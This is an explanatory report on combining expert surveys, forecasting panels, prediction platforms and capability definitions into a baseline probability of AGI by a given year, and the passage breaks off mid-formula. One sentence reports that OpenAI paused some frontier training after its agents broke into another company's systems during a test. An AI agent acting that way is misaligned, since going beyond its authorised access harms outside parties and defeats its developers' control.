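# Combining surveys, capability gaps and recent progress into a baseline probability of AGI by a given year

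## What a baseline probability of AGI by a given year means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats humans across most cognitive work. A baseline probability of AGI by a given year is a starting estimate of the chance that such AI will exist by then. Forecasters assemble it from existing forecasts and evidence before they add any new arguments. To interpret a baseline such as "20% by 2035", the reader needs to know which test the AI has to pass and what the forecaster has assumed about the world between now and 2035.

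People use such numbers to plan. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026), a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, considers a book that needs about five years to go from first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of world-changing AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Governments face similar planning decisions on a larger scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, advises them not to optimise around a single date. It points out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable those are.

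A baseline also provides a starting probability to update when new evidence appears. Suppose the baseline is 20% by 2035, and a new result is twice as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. The odds move from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability from 20% to 33%. This update counts the result twice if the baseline already reflected it, for example because the surveyed experts knew of the result when they answered.

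An all-things-considered forecast differs from a baseline because it is one person's final view, after every adjustment. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, releases both its model's raw outputs and its members' final views. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, puts Eli Lifland's median for automated coding about a year and a half later than the model's. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is a year and a half earlier than the model's, because Lifland thinks the model leaves out ways in which AI would speed up its own development.

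The gap can be far wider than that. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs a model from the research group Epoch AI on answers that superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI, roughly AI with the impact of the industrial revolution, by 2070. When a follow-up survey asked superforecasters directly, their answer was 3.75%. Anyone building a baseline has to decide what to do with both numbers. In its own review of forecasts, Epoch AI separates the two kinds of judgement. Its staff's weights reflect how much they trust each model and need not match their personal timelines.

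To avoid "deference cascades", one commenter on Ord's essay states probabilities close to a personal view, before adjusting for what other experts think. Such probabilities are more useful for a baseline, because if every forecaster has already averaged in everyone else's views, pooling their answers counts the same opinions several times.

### The arrival curve

The probability of AGI by a given year is one point on an arrival curve, which shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. Statisticians call this curve a cumulative distribution function and write it F(y) = P(T ≤ y), where T is the year of arrival. The curve never falls. It reaches 25% at the lower quartile, 50% at the median and 75% at the upper quartile. The years at which it reaches 10% and 90% are the ends of an 80% interval.

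The forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction, shows its results in this form. In an early-2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was 2030, the quartiles were 2026 and 2038, and 1.7% of the probability was left for dates after 2199. That 1.7% has to cover both arrival after 2199 and no arrival at all, since an arrival curve need not reach 100%.

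Two forecasts can share a median and still disagree badly about 2030. Take two forecasters at the end of 2026 who both give 2040 as their median, 14 years away. Suppose that for each of them the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Then

P(AGI within t years) = Φ( ln(t/14) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and σ sets the width. Give the first forecaster a narrow curve, σ = 0.5, and the second a broad one, σ = 1.5.

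| By the end of | Narrow curve | Broad curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 20% |
| 2035 | 19% | 38% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 86% | 64% |
| 2060 | 96% | 72% |

For 2030, t is 4 and ln(4/14) is about −1.25. Dividing by 0.5 for the narrow curve gives −2.5, and less than 1% of a bell curve lies below that point. Dividing by 1.5 for the broad curve gives −0.84, and 20% lies below that. These are the two forecasters' probabilities of AGI by 2030, even though both have a median of 2040. The probability that AGI arrives after 2060 or never is 4% on the narrow curve and 28% on the broad one.

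Published forecasts tend to be lopsided, with a long tail of late dates. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, but the cumulative chance by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Mixing up these summaries causes errors. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with newer medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but by less than readers of those articles would have inferred.

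### The tests behind the word AGI

Forecasters use AGI and similar terms for quite different events. Two of the tests, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that survey. Transformative AI (TAI) goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a page on the prediction-market site Manifold, copies the full criteria of the Metaculus question. The last test comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its wording.

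| Test | What has to be true | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | Cheaper than humans |
| FAOL | For every occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | Cheaper than humans |
| TAI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Not specified | None |
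| Metaculus | One unified system passes a conversation test, a robotics test, a knowledge test and a coding test | One assembly task | None |
| LEAP | A system on the market beats the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times the cost of human labour |

Metaculus sets four concrete conditions. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, conducted over text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions to expose the machine. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions. It must average 90% on a question-and-answer set covering many subjects, with at least 75% in each. It must solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt. A single system must meet all four conditions,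 rather than a bundle of specialised programs, so it must be able, for instance, to report on its progress while it builds the car.

HLMI and FAOL are the broadest definitions. Both include manual work such as surgery or wiring a house, though they exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. Because the word is "every", a single task that machines can't do is enough to delay the date. LEAP's test should usually be easier to meet. It excludes manual work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and lets the machine cost five times as much as the person. It is stricter in one respect, because the machine has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, while the ESPAI wording doesn't specify which human workers to compare it with. LEAP's question also depends on whether more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, so its forecasters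 have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology.

HLMI and FAOL have nearly the same definition, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Yet respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The order of the questions may matter, as may an extra assumption included only in the HLMI question. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that respondents pictured jobs like the priesthood staying human, although they were instructed to set such cases aside.

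The Metaculus test is hard to rank. 80,000 Hours finds it too strict, because robotics lags behind and a system could do most remote office work without being able to assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours also finds the test too lax, because none of its four parts covers long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Sources also define the same terms differently. Sarma and colleagues note that an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI to mean machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals and that double the pace of scientific progress. His definition is narrower than Karnofsky's, which is based on a comparison with the industrial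 revolution.

### Feasibility and deployment

Unlike the other tests, TAI concerns AI's effects on the world. It could come before HLMI, if AI transformed research before it could replace plumbers, or well after it, if firms and regulators moved slowly. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; people use it in ordinary products and workflows; and it begins to affect productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

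How long the stages take is uncertain, so adding a fixed lag to a capability date does not give a deployment date. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

HLMI and FAOL both belong to the first stage, because the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". This distinction can get lost in retelling. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. LEAP's test sits a little further along, since the system must be on sale. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists a related common error, which is forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will".

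### A forecast with no test

One of the nine predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It includes no test for whether AGI has arrived. Other predictions on the list are much easier to check. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, and another is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. The annual report grades its predictions a year later as hits, partial hits or misses.

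The prediction "AGI 2027" doesn't define AGI, so a grader could use the same facts to call it correct under a loose definition and wrong under HLMI. It also gives no probability, which is needed both to score a forecast against what happened and to average it with other forecasts. Reading it as 100% would probably overstate what its author believes, and any lower figure would be a guess. A baseline can therefore use the prediction only as a signal of confidence.

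A precise test has drawbacks too. One reader objected to Ord that his milestones were too vague, since people could argue for years over whether AI "could take over". Ord answered that with a checkable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecaster must also work out how that date relates to the events that matter. Such a milestone also makes the forecast depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay human for legal reasons. Both points seem right. Vague concepts work well enough while AGI is far off but fail near the threshold, so a forecast for 2030 needs a sharper test than one for 2080. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether current systems count as AGI.

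### Conditions hidden in the number

"By 2050" and "by 2050, given that it happens this century" are different claims, and LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 shows how easily one turns into the other. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute put this in a heading as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, which a hurried reader will take for a 50% chance. To get the unconditional figures, multiply by 0.8:

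- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional median is the year at which the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that year at about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. This is approximate because the calculation multiplies the median answers to two questions rather than each expert's own two answers.

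Other forecasts assume that nothing major disrupts progress. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, for HLMI but not for FAOL, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by some year without a disruption and a 20% chance with one, and a disruption has a 30% chance of happening, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%. The survey's wording leaves unclear whether a deliberate slowdown counts as a disruption, and a respondent who was thinking of wars and pandemics may not have considered a treaty. Sarma and colleagues also largely assume that current investment and scaling persist, but they note that a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could end them. The Metaculus and LEAP questions include no such assumption, so their forecasters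 should have allowed for all of these possibilities.

As of 2026, a deliberate slowdown is a realistic possibility. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) records that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and that Anthropic's chief executive and employees of several leading labs called for slower capability gains. Ord thinks a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible. Anyone who agrees should give a lower unconditional probability of AGI by a given year than they would if they assumed no such treaty, and should say which probability they are reporting.

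### The kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence for a baseline comes from surveys of AI researchers and panels of practised forecasters. Other evidence is calculated, either from how often comparable events have happened (base rates) or from quantities such as computing power and research effort (formal models). Lists of capability gaps identify abilities that AGI is thought to need and that current systems lack or perform unreliably. Reviews of recent progress measure how fast those gaps are closing, and the record of past forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust any of these methods. Because the results refer to different tests and rest on different assumptions, anyone combining them has to convert them to estimates of the same event before averaging them.

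## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

Since at least 2009, researchers have asked experts when they expect human-level AI. The surveys differ in whom they ask and how they word the question, and either difference can change the answer by decades.

### Surveys from 2012 to 2019

The best-known early survey dates from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used the easier definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions.

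Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, objected to the sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) because only 29 of the 170 respondents were top-cited authors, while 72 came from an AGI conference. AGI was then a specialised area, and most AI researchers worked on narrow tasks such as playing Go or reading mammograms. The AGI group also replied at more than twice the rate of the top-cited authors and gave a median of 2040, compared with 2050 for the top-cited authors. People who had chosen to work on general intelligence therefore had a considerable influence on the overall median of 2040.

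The first round of ESPAI, in 2016, surveyed a whole population of researchers instead of the hand-picked groups used before. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them (21%) answered. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within about 45 years and of FAOL within about 120 years. Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who is in the sample.

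In 2018, for *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked attendees of three conferences when AI could automate given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% was thus forecast to take as long as reaching 90%, which matters when comparing a survey whose test is "every task" with one whose test is "90% of jobs". Attendees of a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of the two general conferences.

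Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the next large survey in late 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the results. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two machine-learning conferences. About 20% took part, and 296 of them made up the forecasting sample. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, a year away from the 2016 result. Zhang's team defined such intelligence as machines able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the team also reworded many other questions. The "almost" should have made this definition easier to meet than ESPAI's, but the forecast date was nearly the same.

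Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2022

AI Impacts repeated ESPAI in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions. For the 2022 round it wrote to a random half of the authors at the two original conferences. In 2023 it added four more publication venues and found 18,459 working email addresses. A pilot group that was offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one, so the team then offered the money to everyone. Grace and colleagues give these results, with the 2016 dates for comparison:

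| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

No respondent answered every question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 gave usable forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, a much smaller gap than the one between the medians. Individual answers ranged from the next few years to centuries away. The larger sample in 2023 made the estimate of the average more precise, but respondents did not agree any more closely.

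The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved by 13 years and the FAOL date moved by 48. The team tested these two shifts in half of the sample, and both were statistically significant. The new venues don't seem to explain the change, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

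AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024, but in late October 2025 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers are now three years old. Their age matters because the forecast had shifted by thirteen years in the little more than a year before they were collected.

### Two ways of asking the same thing

ESPAI tests the effect of its wording by giving random subsets of respondents different versions of a question. Because the subsets are random, a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

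In one experiment, half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half saw fixed years and estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way. In 2023, however, the fixed-probability group put the 50% point 17 years ahead, in 2040, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years ahead, in 2057. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

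The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups. A planner who reads the probability of AGI by 2035 off the combined curve will get a higher figure than researchers tend to give when asked about that year directly, because the fixed-years format draws more sceptical answers.

The second experiment compares answers about tasks with answers about occupations. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) has come more than sixty years after the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in every round, and in 2023 the gap was 69 years. The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI question, came after respondents had estimated when machines could replace a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just tried to think of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for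 all occupations.

The answers about AI researchers conflict with the HLMI forecast even more plainly. 80,000 Hours puts the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 at 5%, and the chance of HLMI in the early 2030s at 25%. HLMI covers every task, including AI research, so it cannot be more likely than AI that can do an AI researcher's job. Comparing a median with an average of curves may explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain a factor of five.

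A third estimate from the same survey avoids asking for a date at all. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. If an area covers a fraction *f* in *t* years and keeps the same pace, the remaining wait is

t × (1 − f) / f.

A researcher who has spent ten years in computer vision and thinks the field has come 40% of the way would, at that rate, expect another 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15 years. The median projection was 19 years, close to the HLMI forecast of 24 years and far below the FAOL forecast of 93 years.

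The projection has errors in both directions. It assumes constant speed, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Correcting for this would make the projected date earlier. But each projection covers a single area, and HLMI depends on the slowest area, which would make the date later. The projection therefore gives some support to the HLMI date, though not enough to justify dropping FAOL. Tom Adamczewski, in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats HLMI and FAOL as two measurements of one event and gets a median of 2073 from the same 2023 data, partly by fitting and averaging the curves differently.

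### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP is newer and has fewer respondents, but it surveys them every month. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up in 2025 to survey computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the experts disagreed widely, and that their forecasts as a group were far more conservative than the public statements of AI company leaders.

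The panel's AGI forecast comes from wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Asking when most panelists will agree that AGI exists is practical because the panel can settle the question by voting, but it adds an unknown delay. Most panelists might not be convinced until a year or two after a system meets the written test, particularly as the test covers every primarily non-physical occupation and nobody is likely to have measured them all. They could also agree before any system passes, if they come to use the word loosely. The institute's post is slightly inconsistent about the test. The main text requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote requires it to beat "top human performance"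 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Someone who had the footnote in mind would reasonably have given a later date.

For a similar question in the first wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel in November 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A reader objected that the question had instead asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

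The share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability that the panel as a whole will settle on it. Suppose one expert is certain that 23 of every 100 panelists will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both should answer 23%, since that is the share each expects. But the first expert sees no chance that the panel as a whole will settle on "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. The published average doesn't distinguish between these two views. The institute corrected the wording, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

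The AGI question in wave 8 doesn't have this defect. It asked for the probability that the share would pass 50%, so the 80% is a real probability, although it is the probability that a majority will hold a view.

Wave 8 was also the first to repeat an earlier question, which gives some idea of how the panel's views are changing. The question was how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Many individual forecasts changed by more than the averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

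The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June and focused on harm from AI. The institute planned to cover benefits in the wave after that.

### Tournaments, forecasting groups and open platforms

Superforecasters had already considered AGI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute held in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and subject experts, took part from June to October. The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for both accuracy and persuasive argument. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. The test for AGI was again an opinion, in this case whether Nick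 Bostrom would affirm that it exists.

In the follow-up survey, the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 3.75% probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world's real output exceeds that of every earlier year by more than 15%. This is consistent with their answer about AGI, because someone can believe that AGI is fairly likely this century and still doubt that it would produce growth on that scale. The 3.75% should therefore not go into a baseline for AGI.

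The LEAP figures suggest that superforecasters have since raised their estimates considerably. They give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. That is nearly twice what the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050, though the comparison is loose because the people and the exact questions differ. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions, so there is no simple reason to prefer one group's view of AGI to the other's.

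Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records in competitions, gave 2043 as its median year for AGI in a January 2023 forecast. It defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts.

Metaculus forecasts have moved the most. In 2020 the median forecast for a general AI system was around 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Grace and colleagues record that the median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 at the start of 2025. By February 2026 the median had moved later, to 2033, with a 25% chance of such a system by 2029. An average of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Manifold and Kalshi was 2031 on 23 May 2026, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043.

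Metaculus forecasts are much more up to date than any survey because forecasters can revise them the day a new result comes out. But anyone can join, so the forecasters are people who find the question interesting. Those who are wrong about 2040 also won't learn this for a long time.

### People who work on AGI or its risks

The earliest dates come from people who work most closely on the subject. Organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Nearly three-quarters gave at least a 50% chance by 2035. AGI here meant a system, or collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers.

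That test includes a good deal of physical work. Some respondents remarked that it had pushed their dates later, and one put the difference at one to three years. LEAP's test leaves physical work out, and its experts answered only about two months after the summit's attendees. Yet LEAP's median is decades later:

| Group | Asked | Test | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test | 2043 |
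| ESPAI authors | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI authors | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four-part test, including robotics | 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | More than 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | About 2057 (2050 if it happens this century) |

Neither the definition nor the date of the survey can easily explain the 24-year gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts. The delay before a panel majority agrees might account for a few of those years, but most of the gap must come from differences in who was surveyed. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make a career of preparing for it, and people who think it is a century away rarely attend a summit on existential security. The attendees also talk to one another and read the same memos, so their 59 answers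 provide less information than 59 independent answers would.

Company leaders' forecasts vary more than their reputation implies. Elon Musk gave xAI's Grok 5 about a 10% chance of achieving AGI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2024 that AGI would arrive within about five years and later that it was already here, while Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, put it at least a decade away and "probably much more". These people can see unreleased systems, but some also rely on their predictions to raise money or recruit staff. 80,000 Hours concludes that progress will most likely be slower than company leaders expect, though perhaps by only a few years. Forecasters setting a baseline can treat the leaders' statements as hints about unpublished results, but few of the statements include a probability or a way to test them.

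### Who answers a survey and who doesn't

A response rate of 15% leaves a wide range of possible views among the people invited. Suppose half of those who answered think AGI is more likely than not by 2050. The share of everyone invited who think so could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondents agree, to 92.5%, if they all do. Narrowing that range requires evidence about whether non-respondents think differently from respondents.

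AI Impacts has some evidence on whether non-response biased its survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views little to react to. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who began it finished. AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher. They tend to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the HLMI date slightly earlier. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population.

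Non-respondents' opinions are harder to check than their backgrounds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because so many took what Dietterich called an "AI-doomer" perspective. In the AI Impacts reply, Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents skipped the survey for reasons related to their views. Grace doubts the figure is that high and thinks the effect would be small even if it were.

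The second part of that claim seems to understate the problem. Ten percent of the 85% who didn't answer is 8.5% of everyone invited, more than half the number who answered. If all of those people would have given very late dates, adding them would move the median to the current 78th percentile of the answers. This is an extreme case based on a very small poll, and some refusers may well expect AGI early, but it shows that a modest amount of principled refusal could matter.

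In Grace's survey, people who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is Grace's strongest evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. It concerns risk, however, and does not directly test the forecasts of dates.

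Forecasts also depend on who is invited. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Consistent with this, people at meetings devoted to general or human-level AI gave earlier dates than other researchers in both 2012–13 and 2018. ESPAI reduces this problem by inviting authors from across machine learning, but doesn't remove it, since people choose a career in AI partly because they expect it to work. LEAP's economists and policy researchers add knowledge of how firms and governments behave, though they know less about the technology.

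### What an unstable answer is worth

A typical ESPAI respondent spends about 15 minutes on the survey, and only 7.6% reported having thought a great deal about when smarter-than-human machines will arrive. Some critics therefore dismiss the results. They argue that if a researcher's date can shift from 23 years away to 92 depending on whether the question is worded in terms of tasks or jobs, the researcher has no considered view, and one should listen to people who have thought about it for longer.

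People who have thought longer about when AGI will arrive disagree with one another. In the summer of 2022, ESPAI's quick answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2060. Over the same months, superforecasters spent weeks arguing about AI in the persuasion tournament and gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050. The safety leaders of 2026, who have spent years thinking mainly about AI, say 2033. Hard thinking seems to have strengthened views that differed for other reasons, so trusting the people who think hardest would not give a single date.

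Grace and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research and have no special skill in forecasting, and that the framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged answers. Their defence is that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Whether this applies depends on the kind of error. If each answer contains a private error of typical size σ and an error *b* that everyone shares, the average of *n* answers is off by roughly

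b, plus or minus σ/√n.

With 1,714 respondents, the effect of errors specific to each person shrinks by a factor of about 41, but the effect of errors they share does not shrink. Whether a question fixes the years or the probabilities shifts the answers of a whole group of respondents together, so the difference between the two formats is a shared error. At least one format must be off by 8.5 years or more, and a larger sample would not fix this.

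In the AI Impacts reply, Grace also defends the surveys on the grounds that governments cannot avoid guessing. Any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone rests on somebody's view of what is coming, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Grace adds that the results are rough estimates, which should usually prompt closer study rather than action on the exact numbers. Grace's argument is a sound reason to include the surveys in a baseline, but it doesn't help determine how much weight they should have.

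Comparisons between surveys with the same wording are more reliable than the dates themselves. When a survey repeats a question in the same format a year later and the predicted date moves thirteen years earlier, much of the shared error cancels out, so the shift is good evidence that researchers changed their minds. It is weaker evidence that they were right to, because they may have overreacted to ChatGPT in 2023 or underreacted to slower-looking progress in the years before it.

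The HLMI and FAOL curves are 69 years apart at 50% but only ten years apart at 10%, which they reach in 2027 and 2037 respectively. Their probabilities for a given year can still differ widely. By 2037 the FAOL curve is at 10%, while the HLMI curve, which passes 25% in the early 2030s and 50% in 2047, is at roughly a third. The same population of researchers, surveyed in the same month, therefore gave two starting probabilities for 2037 that differ by a factor of about three.

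## Turning many people's answers into one probability curve

Each ESPAI respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts later built the published curves from those pairs. In a 2024 analysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski divides this work into two steps: fitting a continuous curve to each person's three answers, and pooling the curves into one. The fitting method has little effect on the result, but the pooling method can change the probability for a given year by a factor of two or more.

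### Fitting a curve to three answers

The curves are necessary because half of the respondents answered in years and half in probabilities, and an analyst can't average the two. Once each person has a full curve, the analyst can read a probability for 2035 from it, whichever format that person saw. Curves also let the analyst compare survey rounds, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one survey and 2043 in the next.

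Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. It gives the probability of arrival within t years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail of late dates, which suits a waiting time.

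A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not all three. For example, if someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, the only gamma curve through both points reaches 90% at about 53 years. That curve fits well if the person's answer for 90% was 50 years, but if it was 150 years, no gamma curve can match all three answers and the software chooses the closest fit.

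Which curve is least bad depends on how the analyst measures the misfit. Write pᵢ for the probability the person gave and qᵢ for the curve's probability at the same date. Two common measures are

squared error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

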